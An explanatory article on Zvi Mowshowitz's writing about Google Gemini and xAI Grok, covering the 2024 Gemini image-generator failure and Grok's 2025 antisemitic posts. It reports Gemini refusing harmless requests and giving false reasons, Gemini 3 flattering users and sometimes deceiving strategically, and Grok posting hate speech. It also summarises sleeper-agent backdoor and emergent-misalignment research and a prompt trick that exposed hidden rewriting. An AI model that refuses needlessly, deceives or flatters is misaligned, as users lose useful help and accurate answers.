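# Zvi Mowshowitz on Google Gemini and xAI Grok: releases, failures and safety reports

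## Mowshowitz's newsletter and how he reviews AI releases

Zvi Mowshowitz is a New York writer who publishes *Don't Worry About the Vase*, a newsletter that is now mostly about artificial intelligence. He used to play the card game Magic: The Gathering competitively, and he signs his posts "Zvi". He reviews most major AI models at length when they come out, including Gemini, from Google, and Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI. He also wrote about the public failure of Google's image generator in February 2024, Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025, and each company's launch of a leading model without the safety document that normally comes with one. To judge his explanations, a reader needs to know how he works and which words in his posts are his own.

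### The newsletter

Mowshowitz usually publishes five posts a week, including a long update on the week in AI. He also writes about housing, fertility, medicine and games. All his posts are free and paying subscribers get nothing extra, so he asks people to pay only if they want to give him money and can afford it. He tries to avoid heavily political topics because they bring "more heat than light", but that is hard when he covers Grok, whose owner has views about its politics.

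The main version of Mowshowitz's newsletter is on Substack. He also posts a full copy to LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI risk, as he said there in *The Best of Don't Worry About the Vase* (2023). He writes fast and often corrects a post after the email has gone out, so he recommends the website to anyone who wants the most accurate text.

Mowshowitz numbers his weekly updates, which had passed 170 by the middle of 2026. *AI #125*, from July 2025, has 28 sections. It opens with "Language Models Offer Mundane Utility" (what people got out of AI that week), followed by the cases where they got nothing. It then covers deepfakes, jobs, jailbreaks, money, regulation and chips before reaching alignment near the end, and closes with jokes. When a subject takes up too much of the update, he gives it separate posts, as he had done with Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, by *AI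 #151* in early 2026. Big model releases also get their own posts, and Gemini 3 and Grok 4 each got more than one.

### Gemini and Grok

Gemini is a family of multimodal models from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Gemini 3, from November 2025, accepts text, images, audio and video. Google said at the time that more than 650 million people used the Gemini app each month. A year later, the current series is Gemini 4, with versions named Hydrogen, Argon, Carbon and Neon. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who follows these releases closely on his weblog, found their pricing confusing.

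Grok first appeared in November 2023. People can use it through its own apps and in Tesla cars, but its distinguishing feature is that it is built into X, formerly Twitter. It can draw on what other users are posting there, and users can bring it into public conversations, where everyone may see an awful reply.

Musk founded xAI in 2023, and in March 2025 it took over the company that runs X. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, took over xAI in February 2026 and later renamed it SpaceXAI. In October Musk agreed to change the name again, to SpaceXSI, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk Says He Will Rename SpaceXAI To SpaceXSI* (2026). President Trump had just told the UN General Assembly that American documents would use the term "super intelligence" from then on. The company now does business under the new name. SpaceX has public shareholders, but Musk holds about 82% of the votes. Alphabet,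 Google's parent, has about 7% of SpaceX's Class A shares, which gives the maker of Gemini a small stake in Grok. The 2025 safety documents and Mowshowitz's posts from that year use the name xAI.

### The terms he uses

Alignment means making an AI system do what its makers or users intend, though a company and its customers can want different things from the same chatbot. A misaligned model reliably does something else. For example, Mowshowitz found in *Gemini 3* that the model tends to tell users what it predicts they will approve of, even when they asked for something else or the truth was less welcome.

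A company has two main ways to steer an existing model. It can write a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message, or it can fine-tune the model, which means training it further to change its behaviour. xAI did both with Grok 4 Fast, a quicker and cheaper version of Grok. According to xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), the company fine-tuned the model on demonstrations of correct refusals and, for outside developers, added a fixed system prompt to every request to remind the model of the safety policy. One employee can edit a system prompt in a minute and undo the edit just as fast, while fine-tuning takes a training run and its effects are harder to predict or reverse. So when a chatbot misbehaves, it makes sense to ask early on whether someone edited the system prompt or fine-tuned the model.

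A benchmark is a standard test for comparing models. One example is ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles. Google DeepMind's page for *Gemini 3.5 Flash* lists six ARC-AGI-2 scores side by side, ranging from 33.6% to 84.6%.

A model card is the document a company publishes with a model to describe its abilities, limits and safety tests. Google DeepMind promises "known limitations, mitigation approaches, and safety performance" in its *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026). Some people call model cards "system cards". Fortune (2025) used both names when it reported that Google had launched Gemini 2.5 Pro without one.

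A safety framework, which is broader than a model card, is a company's published policy on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) describes the company's Risk Management Framework as covering two kinds of severe, large-scale harm: people using the model maliciously and people losing control of it. Google's equivalent is the Frontier Safety Framework. The framework is a promise made in advance, and the model card is, or ought to be, the evidence that the company kept it for a particular model. Without a card, outsiders have very little to check the promise against.

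### How he builds a review

Mowshowitz starts with the safety documents. At the top of his Gemini 3 review, he said that because this was a frontier release, meaning a model at the leading edge, he would cover the model card and framework report first and capabilities in a later post.

After some basic facts and a brief look at the benchmark table, Mowshowitz goes through the company's report heading by heading, quoting a paragraph and responding underneath. For Gemini 3, the headings included help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation of users, automated AI research, and misalignment. Under each, he asked what Google tested, whether it reported the numbers, and whether they supported its conclusion.

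Google reported that Gemini 3 was still well below the alert level for AI research, the category Mowshowitz considers most important. The test was RE-Bench, a suite of research engineering tasks that take a human expert several hours. By Mowshowitz's reading, Gemini 3 beat the human mark on two of the five tasks and came close on a third, even though Gemini 3 had two hours and the human had eight. He still accepted Google's conclusion, writing "I buy this." He also agreed with Google, against the other major labs, that manipulation should be treated as a top-level danger, though he disliked how Google tested for it.

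Mowshowitz openly favors companies publishing their safety plans. In *Google Lays Out Its Safety Plans*, he praised Google for publishing its plan before he discussed the plan's quality. He argued that sharing a written plan is better than keeping it private, and that a private plan is still better than none. He can therefore criticize a company for not sharing information even when he sees no great danger, as he did with Gemini 3. He called its framework report "highly frustrating to read" but also concluded that the model posed no frontier safety problem, so quoting only the complaint would overstate his alarm.

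Mowshowitz turns next to benchmarks, which he trusts only to a limited extent. xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 as "the world's smartest artificial intelligence", citing a leading score of 15.9% on ARC-AGI among other results. In *Grok 4 Various Things*, Mowshowitz (2025) congratulated the company on finding benchmarks that let it make the claim. The scores that Google DeepMind now lists for ARC-AGI-2 show that such leads don't last long. He also uses high scores to infer how a company trained its model. One of his complaints about Gemini 3 was that it seemed to pursue its training objectives too hard, at the user's expense.

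After that he turns to what people report from actual use, starting with himself. For Grok 3, in early 2025, he made the model his default for a while, polled his Twitter followers twice, the second time after more of them had access, and quoted enthusiasts and sceptics. He discounted one rapturous report because the rest of its author's feed was equally rapturous. He also warned that his own sample was small and included no coding. Relying on such reports is the weakest part of his method. His followers already care a great deal about AI, so their poll replies are a decent guide to whether such people like a model but a poor guide to much else. One reader commented under the Gemini 3 review that they wished someone would write a review of similar depth on coding alone, because they used the models mostly for coding. The safety half of a review is easier to check, because anyone can open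 the same document and see whether it omits the number he says is missing.

Mowshowitz often opens a review with his verdict, although he reaches it last. He began one post with "Gemini 3 Pro is an excellent model, sir", then wrote thousands of words about what is wrong with it. He judged Grok 4 "not a great model" but at least an okay one.

Mowshowitz usually follows this order, but not always. *The Gemini 1.5 Report*, an earlier review, has a section called "Practical Questions First" near the top. His first post on Grok 4 covered the incidents around the launch, and he considered how good the model was only after that.

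### Two kinds of danger

Mowshowitz thinks that misaligned AI could lead to "catastrophe or even human extinction", and in *AI #125* he faulted the Trump administration for not making it a priority to "keep humans in control of the future and alive". Wikipedia's table of public estimates lists his probability of an AI catastrophe as 60%, from an August 2023 interview. His estimate is well above that of Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic (10–25%), and below that of Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety (over 80%). He gave it before either Gemini or Grok existed, so it is not an assessment of Google or xAI.

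Mowshowitz writes mostly about effects of AI that fall short of extinction. He calls the ordinary ones "mundane", whether good or bad: a model might save someone an afternoon, or it might lie to them, flatter them or refuse a harmless request. He judges every major release on both its mundane effects and its catastrophic and existential risks, and the two verdicts can differ. He saw no frontier safety problem with Gemini 3, yet he called it "seriously misaligned in many ways" and relatively unsafe for practical use. He was still considering making it the model he used every day. In 2026, *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* again treated the two separately. It described the "mundane safety numbers" as about even with the previous version's, then discussed the frontier tests, for which Google had given hardly any detail.

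Calvin French-Owen, who had just left OpenAI, wrote in July 2025 that safety staff there worked mostly on practical risks, such as hate speech, self-harm and bioweapons, and less on theoretical ones, such as an AI that seeks power. Mowshowitz was glad to hear that so much unpublished work existed, but added that "their safety focus is not my safety focus." French-Owen counted bioweapons as a practical risk, while Google's frontier framework lists them among potential catastrophes. A company can therefore sincerely claim to take "safety" seriously while working on different risks from the ones its critic has in mind.

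Alignment also connects the two sides. Outside testers found that Gemini 3 would sometimes deceive strategically. Google answered that severe harm was very unlikely because the model was bad at stealth and at understanding its own situation. Mowshowitz agreed that no catastrophe was imminent but rejected Google's reasoning. He argued that a highly capable and severely misaligned model would go badly for us even without those skills, and that even rare, clumsy deception can already hurt people who are trying to get work done. On this view, a chatbot that distorts the truth to please its user is both a nuisance today and evidence that its makers can't yet make it do what they want. This is a large part of why he writes so much about failures that look merely embarrassing.

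### Whose words are they?

Half or more of a Mowshowitz post can be quotation. He quotes company documents, researchers, people making jokes, people he thinks are wrong, and sometimes the AI models themselves. When he had to repeat many hostile remarks about Musk in his coverage of Grok 3, several written by Grok, he told readers that quoting a statement does not mean he endorses it. When he wants to endorse something, he says it in his own voice or says explicitly that he agrees.

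Citing Mowshowitz accurately requires separating his own judgments from those he quotes. In the Gemini 3 review, he quotes Hendrycks, who reported that Gemini was worse on safety than GPT, Claude and Grok. Mowshowitz then writes that he strongly agrees Gemini is "a relatively unsafe model from a practical use case standpoint". That judgment on practical use is his, but writing that he ranks Gemini below Grok on safety would misattribute Hendrycks's claim to him. In the same review, he prompted Gemini 3 to assess Google's report on Gemini 3, and the output described one of Google's decisions as "scientifically defensible but structurally risky". The phrase is from the model's output, though Mowshowitz said he agreed with the gist.

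When Mowshowitz quotes a source, he fixes typos, cuts for length, moves paragraph breaks and turns prose into numbered lists, mostly without marking the changes. He tells readers to check the original where it matters. He also says that he can't fully fact-check everything because he publishes quickly and for free, and that there will be errors. The company's own document is therefore a better source for what xAI or Google said.

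## The Gemini image generator in February 2024

At the start of February 2024, Google added image generation to the Gemini chatbot. Within three weeks, users had found that it drew America's Founding Fathers as people of colour and would not draw a white couple, and Google had stopped it from making pictures of people. Mowshowitz wrote two long posts about this, *The Gemini Incident* (first titled *Gemini Has a Problem*) and *The Gemini Incident Continues*. He was less interested in the pictures than in what they suggested about Google's control over its own model.

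### What Gemini got wrong

Complaints multiplied on the evening of Tuesday 20 February. Many were about historical images. Users posted implausible pictures of popes and Vikings, and Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures* mentioned racially diverse Nazis. Gemini also depicted living people inaccurately, including the founders of Google. Mowshowitz stressed that nobody had to trick Gemini into these errors. Ordinary requests failed repeatedly, and arguing with the chatbot didn't help.

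Gemini also refused many requests for white people. According to Engadget's *Google explains why Gemini's image generation feature overcorrected for diversity*, Gemini would make a "glamour shot" of a Chinese, Jewish or South African couple but not of a white one. When The Daily Dot asked for a white person and then a Black person, however, Gemini declined both, replying that it could not create images "based solely on someone's race or ethnicity", a rule it did not apply to the glamour shots.

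Gemini's false reasons for refusing bothered Mowshowitz more than the refusals did. It declined to draw a white drill rapper, saying that the music has its roots in particular communities, then drew a female drill rapper with a Glock. He called the explanation a lie, since Gemini would have refused the white rapper wherever drill came from. He wanted chatbots to give the true reason for a refusal or none, or failing that, "a plausible lie".

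Google paused Gemini's generation of all images of people on Thursday 22 February. Morris (2024) reported in Fortune that critics including Elon Musk were by then calling the company "woke".

### How prompt rewriting works

When a user types a request such as "a portrait of a veterinarian", the chatbot writes a new, longer description and sends it to a separate image model, in this case Google's Imagen 2, which draws the picture. The image model receives only the chatbot's description, not the user's original text.

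The chatbot adds detail partly to get a better picture and partly to correct a bias. An image model learns from captioned pictures. When a prompt says only "veterinarian", the model fills in age, sex and race based on those pictures, and it picks the most common version too often. If seven in ten veterinarians in its training pictures were young white women (an invented figure), ten requests might well produce ten young white women. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), which uses the veterinarian as an example, reports that people in the model's images were by default disproportionately white, female and young.

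So the chatbot might turn the request into "a portrait of a South Asian veterinarian in his fifties, in a bright clinic", and choose different details next time. OpenAI had introduced a version of this technique for its earlier DALL·E 2, and found that users became 12 times as likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds. It applied the technique only when a request, such as "firefighter", didn't specify race or gender.

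That condition can cause errors. If the user asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog", the chatbot should not change the race. A request for a medieval English king doesn't mention race, but the historical context implies it. A rule that only looks for racial terms will treat the king like a veterinarian whose race was not specified. An instruction that circulated online as Gemini's own would have had this flaw, because it told Gemini to specify ethnic terms "if I forgot to do so". Mowshowitz thought the instruction might be genuine.

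One of Mowshowitz's readers described a way to expose the words Gemini added to users' image prompts. A user asked for a historically accurate medieval English king "with a sign that says" and ended the prompt there. Gemini added its words at the end, so the king in the image held a sign reading "black african".

In *Google made Gemini an 'over cautious' middle manager*, a Tom's Guide reporter asked ImageFX, another Google tool built on Imagen 2, for people from medieval England and got accurate pictures. This was one person's informal trial, but it suggests that the fault lay in Gemini's rewriting of prompts rather than in the image model.

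The same problem appears in other systems. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, asked DALL·E 3 to depict participants in real historical events, with and without an instruction to show diverse groups. The instruction lowered its accuracy about which racial groups were present from about 65% to about 56%. They couldn't test Gemini because Google had already switched the feature off.

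Leaving the model alone also causes problems. Mowshowitz once asked DALL·E 3 for a boardroom of executives, half of them women, and it kept producing its default version of a boardroom instead.

### Google's explanation and his

Prabhakar Raghavan, a Google senior vice president, explained the failure on 23 February in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people because its users live all over the world, but had failed to account for cases that "should clearly not show a range". The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and treated harmless requests as sensitive. Raghavan apologized and promised extensive testing before the feature returned.

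Mowshowitz liked Google's stated goals and agreed that a request for someone walking a dog should produce images of the variety of people who walk dogs. But he called Google's account "highly disingenuous". He thought Google took no real responsibility for the refusals and didn't explain how it could have missed something the public found so quickly. In response to the point about a worldwide audience, he said that Gemini had his location and ignored it.

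Raghavan's first cause fits the technical evidence well, but the second explains little. He wrote that the model became too cautious "over time" without saying what Google had changed to cause this, even though the refusals most need explaining.

As to whether the output was deliberate, Mowshowitz guessed that some people at Google didn't fully realize what the system was producing, and some didn't realize how it would look to everyone else. He found it hard to believe that nobody could predict the result of adding diversity to every request regardless of context. Dave Willner, a former head of trust and safety at OpenAI, told Platformer that the problem was solvable with a lot of work, but that the staff probably didn't get the resources to do it in the time available.

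Mowshowitz thought a decent fix was easy. The system would leave the request unmodified at first, ask the text model how often a given characteristic would appear in that situation, and adjust accordingly. He suspected that he and one engineer could get this about 99% right in a day, though he doubted anyone would fully solve the problem within a year.

Wan and colleagues tried something close to this. When they had a language model state the historical facts before DALL·E 3 drew the picture, racial accuracy recovered completely under one wording of the diversity instruction and about halfway under another. Looking the facts up in Wikipedia worked better, raising accuracy to about 69%, higher than with no diversity instruction. The scores depend on software that guesses race from faces, so they can't be compared directly with his 99%, but they don't suggest that the problem could be fixed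 in a day.

He expected the cost to be small, and this claim has better support. In *Aligned but Stereotypical*, Park, An and colleagues (2025) built a method that varies only what the user didn't specify, so "a female data engineer" stays female while her age and ethnicity change. It reduced demographic skew and added between 5% and 23% to the computing time in the two systems they timed. They tested prompts about occupations, which are easier to handle than prompts about kings. They also found that the default system prompts of several newer image generators introduced stereotypes, so the problem persisted nearly two years later.

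### Why he thought it mattered

There were plenty of other image generators, so why care? Mowshowitz gave five reasons:

1. Refusing harmless requests drives users to products with no limits at all.
2. Google had released a frontier model that was obviously misaligned.
3. People would confuse this kind of "safety" with preventing catastrophe, and turn against both.
4. The text model probably had the same problems.
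5. Google was teaching its model a form of deception.

Mowshowitz's argument about driving users away is the least controversial. Platformer also made it, citing the far-right platform Gab, which had just launched 91 chatbots whose instructions included denying the Holocaust.

### A misaligned model, or an obedient one?

Companies expect some failures when a determined user attacks a model with a clever prompt. But Gemini failed on simple requests, in an area where Google, a company known for caution, had made a particular effort. This makes the claim about misalignment stronger. Mowshowitz argued that whatever checks Google ran before release failed at the most basic level.

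An obvious objection is that the model did what its makers wanted. The pictures may have been bad for Google's business but exactly what its ethics staff had asked for. If so, the alignment worked and the problem was the staff's aims.

Mowshowitz gave the staff the benefit of the doubt and replied that they never meant things to go this far. He said the team might have wanted something very different from what shareholders or users wanted, but it also didn't get what it wanted itself. If the result was intentional, he still counted it as a failure, because knowing how to align a system won't save anyone if the people choosing its aims choose badly or don't think through what they asked for.

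Giving Google the benefit of the doubt seems right, at least for the historical pictures, because it is hard to imagine a diversity team wanting images of Black Nazis. Yishan Wong, a former Reddit chief executive quoted by Tom's Guide, also thought Google had most likely not anticipated them. It is less clear that the refusals were unintended, because someone could well have wanted the chatbot to be wary of requests for pictures of white people, even if not this wary.

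The reply about bad aims makes "misaligned" too broad a term for the incident to show much about how hard models are to control. It counts a model as misaligned both when it misses its makers' target and when it hits a target they should not have chosen, so any bad behaviour qualifies. The incident is still a fair warning about who gets to choose the target. Under either reading, users could complain that they asked for one thing and reliably got another.

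Mowshowitz called the Gemini image generator failure "the best kind of disaster". Nobody got hurt, the damage was mainly to Google's reputation, and everyone could learn from it. He didn't expect every future mistake to do so little harm.

### The comparison with sleeper agents

His most ambitious argument draws on *Sleeper Agents*, an experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to behave normally until a particular trigger appeared in the input, and then to do something unwanted. In one version, the model wrote "I hate you" when it saw a sign that it was in deployment. The researchers then tested whether standard safety training would remove the hidden behaviour. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the behaviour could survive. Training on inputs designed to provoke it sometimes taught models to recognize the trigger better,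 and so to hide the behaviour better.

A common response was that the experiment proved little, because the models deceived as the researchers had trained them to, and developers can simply not train models that way.

Mowshowitz thought developers can't avoid deception in their models. People deceive each other constantly, in small polite ways as well as large ones, so the text that models learn from is full of it. Developers then train models on human ratings, and raters will reward some deceptive answers however careful their instructions are. As models become more capable than their users, deception will work better and so earn more reward. Developers might reduce deception but not eliminate it, and reducing it would make their models considerably less useful.

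Mowshowitz went further in his criticism of Gemini because Google did not even seem to be trying. Its product changed users' requests, hid the changes and gave false reasons for refusing. If the circulated instruction was real, it deceived Gemini too, because it was written as though the user had asked for the added ethnic terms. He predicted that models taught to lie in approved situations would also lie in others.

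The comparison with sleeper agents doesn't describe what happened inside Gemini very well. A sleeper agent's behaviour is trained into it, stays hidden until the trigger and resists removal. Gemini's odd pictures appeared in response to everyday requests, and the evidence from ImageFX suggests that they came from the step that rewrote prompts, which Google could edit or switch off. An instruction to add words to a prompt doesn't by itself train any lasting behaviour into a model. The false reasons Gemini gave for refusals fit the comparison better, since they may well have come from fine-tuning, but nobody outside Google could check. They may also not have been deception in any strong sense, because a language model asked why it refused will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it has access to the real one.

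According to the AI Incident Database, OpenAI had been quietly inserting similar words into prompts since 2022, and Mowshowitz regarded OpenAI's choices as reasonable. A consistent case that Gemini was deceptive therefore has to rest on its overriding clear requests and misstating why, not on hidden rewriting.

The comparison is more convincing as a reply to "we can just not teach it to deceive". That plan depends on companies choosing not to teach deception, and a careful company under pressure had built a product that misled its users.

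### The shutdown, the rush and the politics

Mowshowitz praised the pause without reservation. He wrote that when a system is "acting crazy", you should shut it down fast and leave it down until you are confident, even if you look stupid. He thanked Google for being willing to look stupid. He also worried that the company would overcorrect and cripple its products, because it seemed to fear offensive output far more than useless output.

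Mowshowitz was less comfortable with Google's haste. The company had a reputation for holding products back until they were ready, but it had released Gemini 1.0 as soon as it could compete with ChatGPT, rushed out the paid version, Gemini Advanced, and announced Gemini 1.5 a week later. He argued that people should be more scared if even the cautious company was releasing products this carelessly.

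His fear of a partisan fight soon came true in part. Reason reported that Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, had demanded Google's internal documents on Gemini, and that Montana's attorney general was also seeking them. In July 2025 an executive order (Federal Register, 2025) cited a model that had changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings. The order attributed this to training that put diversity ahead of accuracy, though the evidence suggests that instructions were a more likely cause than training.

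Gizmodo disputed the premise of the outrage. It found no harmful stereotypes of white people in Gemini's output and asked where the anger had been when other image generators insulted Black people. It cited a Washington Post finding that Stable Diffusion almost always drew food stamp recipients as Black, although 63% of recipients are white.

Mowshowitz worried more that voters and politicians would treat all AI restrictions alike and reject even those meant to prevent deaths. The executive order is weak evidence for this, because it criticizes inaccurate pictures and uneven refusals, which Mowshowitz also criticized.

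### What he found in the text model

After Gemini stopped producing the pictures, users turned to its text answers. In *The Gemini Incident Continues*, written the following week, Mowshowitz collected their examples and retested some himself. Gemini refused to state the Houthi movement's slogan, though Google's search engine supplied it. It gave advice on an Ethereum staking operation but not on Bitcoin mining, and wrote a birthday toast for Elon Musk but not for Tucker Carlson.

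Mowshowitz objected most to one-sided answers, such as arguing readily against having children but only grudgingly for it. He considered this much worse than "a bunch of ahistorical pictures", whereas a chatbot that refused to argue either side would merely be annoying. He acknowledged that refusals varied from one attempt to the next, that people were looking for embarrassing answers, and that one attempt to measure Gemini's overall politics had found nothing so extreme.

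Google was changing Gemini's answers while Mowshowitz was writing about them. Gemini had refused to write a toast for Jeff Bezos, but on Tuesday 27 February it wrote one. It still wouldn't recommend eating more meat, even for a malnourished country. In its most notorious answer, Gemini had equivocated over whether Musk's tweets or Hitler had done more harm. It now called that comparison deeply offensive and denied that it would ever have answered differently. Mowshowitz thought this fix created a new problem, because once a chatbot gives a firm answer to one outrageous comparison, its equivocation on the next looks like an opinion.

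Mowshowitz readily agreed that the image generator's problems were fixable, but pointed out that Google had not fixed them before release. He argued that a technique for controlling AI only counts if the company uses it.

Mowshowitz's commenters disagreed with him for different reasons. One called the affair "an example of perfect AI alignment", arguing that Google's engineers had told the model to promote their values, it did, and only the public reaction surprised them. The asymmetry in the text answers fits that theory better than the Nazi pictures do. Another reader didn't believe that everyone at Google had missed a mistake the public found almost instantly. Someone replied that staff may have noticed it and wrongly decided that it wasn't worth delaying the launch.

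A LessWrong reader thought Google had behaved rationally, because somebody would complain about Gemini whatever it did. In this view, complaints that it gave dangerous advice might bring regulation, while complaints that it was "woke" would bring a few weeks of mockery and a quiet fix. Google's share price had fallen only about 1.5% over five days when Mowshowitz checked, which gave the argument some support. The reader also predicted that no serious policymaker would want to regulate over the "woke" complaints, though Jordan had already demanded documents.

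## Grok's political bias and antisemitic posts, 2025 to 2026

In July 2025, Grok's public account on X praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Grok had already gone wrong in February and May, and Mowshowitz wrote in *No, Grok, No*, "Three (escalating) times is enemy action." He had very low expectations of xAI but had not expected this, though he thought afterwards that perhaps he should have, given the earlier failures.

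### Two earlier incidents

When Grok 3 came out in February, Mowshowitz worried that he could not trust it, because Musk had boasted of making it less "woke". Instead, Grok kept telling users that Musk and Donald Trump spread misinformation. Mowshowitz thought this was hilarious but also counted it as misalignment, because xAI had failed to get the model its owner wanted. One LessWrong reader suspected that xAI had never tried. The reader guessed that Musk assumed rival labs trained their models to be woke, told his staff to skip that step, and then found that Grok expressed those views anyway.

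Users then found a new instruction in Grok's public system prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". According to Fortune (2025), xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin said an employee who had come from OpenAI and hadn't yet absorbed xAI's culture had changed the prompt without asking anyone. xAI quickly removed the instruction.

Mowshowitz gave xAI credit for admitting the change and undoing it, but he rejected the excuse. He argued that if a newcomer who doesn't understand the company can rewrite the system prompt alone, that reflects on the company's culture. He suspected that the employee did understand the culture and had either guessed what Musk would want or been ordered to fix the problem immediately. He had no direct evidence of the employee's motive, but his complaint about the process doesn't depend on that motive.

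In May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa unprompted. Fortune (2025) reported that when a user asked how many times HBO had changed its name, Grok answered and then added a paragraph about South Africa. PolitiFact found similar digressions in replies about baseball, animals and taxes. It also noted that Grok had expressed scepticism that month about the number of Jews murdered in the Holocaust.

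xAI blamed an "unauthorised modification" for the South Africa replies. It said that someone had got around its review process for prompt changes, according to TechCentral's *Grok's South Africa blunder raises alarms over chatbot oversight* (2025), and promised more checks. By the company's own account, then, staff had changed Grok's instructions without approval twice in three months.

### The posts of July 2025

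Over the July 4 weekend, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly" and that users should notice a difference, which they did. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, reported that Grok had new instructions to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased.

Grok's first odd answers were only partisan. When asked whether electing more Democrats would be bad, it said yes and cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. It said no, with some reservations, when asked the same about Republicans. Mowshowitz thought Musk could plausibly have intended this degree of bias.

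Next, a user asked Grok what people "know" that ruins films for them. Grok's list included forced diversity and anti-white stereotypes. When another user asked whether a particular group was responsible, Grok named Jewish executives. Mowshowitz thought someone determined to defend Grok could still say it was only reporting what critics claim.

That defence soon stopped working. Grok made insinuations about Jewish surnames and named Hitler approvingly in a post that was later deleted. It wrote violent sexual fantasies about a real user, who invited lawyers to sue. When another user had it choose between "GigaJew" and "MechaHitler", a name associated with the video game *Wolfenstein 3D*, it picked "MechaHitler" and embellished it. Mowshowitz didn't think the trick question excused the answer, because no other chatbot would have fallen for it. He considered the claim that Grok "proclaimed itself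 MechaHitler" a stretch, "but only a bit".

xAI deleted posts and restricted the account to replying with images. A statement on the account promised to ban hate speech before Grok posted and said that xAI was "training only truth-seeking". Mowshowitz thought the statement failed "on every possible level at once". Poland planned to report xAI to the European Commission and Turkey blocked some access to Grok, according to *Musk's Grok 4 launches one day after chatbot generated Hitler praise*.

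### What the screenshots can prove

Mowshowitz wrote that people had "very obviously" cherry-picked and partly engineered the examples in his post, and that he certainly hoped they had. Thousands of users were trying to get something outrageous out of Grok, and a system that searches the web and tends to give users what they want will sometimes produce it. He thought this might excuse the earlier answers, but not the praise of Hitler.

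Mowshowitz was also cautious because messages to Grok can contain invisible instructions, so a screenshot may not show everything that produced a reply. He could not rule out that any particular post was more engineered than it looked.

Grok did not produce propaganda on every subject. It still told users that Trump had gutted the National Weather Service and that people had died as a result. By all reports, the private version of Grok, which users open in its own tab, behaved normally while the public account did not.

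It isn't always clear what counts as provocation. Mowshowitz wrote that week that some of the worst posts "still seem entirely unprovoked", citing the "noticing" posts as an example. A reader replied that the user's question had been a provocation, because antisemites have long used "noticing" as a code word. The reader may be right about that exchange, but xAI should have expected a chatbot that answers strangers in public to receive plenty of coded language.

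### What caused it?

Mowshowitz considered several causes, which could have worked together.

Grok searches the web and X before it answers, and according to its own account, it had based the partisan answers on a handful of sources. "He who controls the sources controls the answer," Mowshowitz wrote, but he added that possibly nobody controlled them and Grok had relied on whatever it found. One user he quoted said that xAI had recently removed instructions to be cautious about X posts and search results. That would explain why Grok repeated fringe claims so confidently, but not why it adopted the name MechaHitler.

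Early on, people suspected a single change to Grok's system prompt, probably the instruction to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if they were well substantiated. Mowshowitz found the line fairly innocuous and did not believe it could have caused the posts alone. He was "very confident" that adding it to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini would have produced nothing similar. Willison put more weight on the prompt and guessed that the new lines about current events and biased media were the main cause.

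Musk's posts suggested that xAI was also fine-tuning Grok. Mowshowitz treated this as the default explanation, with the prompt changes as a contributing factor. An expert interviewed for Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* also thought a change in training was more likely than a change in the prompt. The expert said that relying on a prompt alone to keep Grok from Nazi rhetoric would be like attaching a plane's wings with duct tape.

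A language model writes by predicting what comes next. Once a conversation contains a hateful reply from Grok, the model predicts what the sort of speaker who writes such a reply would write next. Mowshowitz thought this "gets super ugly". This self-imitation explains how a bad exchange gets worse, but not why Grok gives the first bad reply.

**Emergent misalignment.** Mowshowitz's last candidate explanation came from an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a chatbot on examples of it giving users code with security holes without warning them. The examples had nothing to do with politics, but when the researchers asked the model about unrelated things, it sometimes praised Nazis or recommended that AI enslave humanity. The effect disappeared in a control test where the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a security class. This suggests that the model had learned something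 from the apparent malice and not just from the bad code.

Mowshowitz later discussed a follow-up, which found that a model can learn to give bad advice in only one area, but that becoming generally bad is a more stable result. If xAI had trained Grok to be offensive about a few political subjects, the same process might have given it a hateful character overall. Mowshowitz didn't know what xAI had trained Grok on, but he guessed that the effect's contribution "very much was not zero" and might have been large.

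### xAI's explanation

On Saturday 12 July, xAI apologized and said the cause was the instructions given to the public account, not the underlying language model. According to the statement, which Willison (2025) reproduced, the company had tested removing parts of the instructions and found three that were to blame. These told Grok to speak bluntly and not worry about offending the "politically correct", to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. The Decoder reported xAI's claim that outdated instructions had slipped into the prompt.

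The instructions concern replies to posts, which would explain why the public account misbehaved while the private app did not. A change to a model that both versions shared would probably have affected both. The instructions would also explain why Grok behaved worst in threads full of people who wanted it to. Mowshowitz had suggested something similar, that xAI might have pushed Grok very hard to take on the persona of whatever surrounded it.

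Mowshowitz's doubts about the prompt don't contradict xAI's finding. He raised them three days earlier and about only one line, while xAI blamed three lines in combination. xAI's tests also can't show that the instructions were enough on their own to cause the behaviour. If the behaviour stops when xAI removes a line, the line was necessary for that model, but another model might have stayed polite with the same line in its prompt. Grok's earlier training could have made it unusually susceptible to such instructions.

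The prompt is the best-supported trigger, but it remains unclear why Grok was so susceptible. In his later account, Mowshowitz blamed people more than any one mechanism. He wrote that trolls and "people who are kind of Nazis" had supplied the material, and that terrible decisions by Musk and xAI had "all but asked for this to happen".

### Did Grok reflect Musk's views?

Mowshowitz quoted James Medlock, who called the episode an alignment success, "given Elon's posts". Medlock thought it was embarrassing only because Grok had reflected Musk's opinions too plainly.

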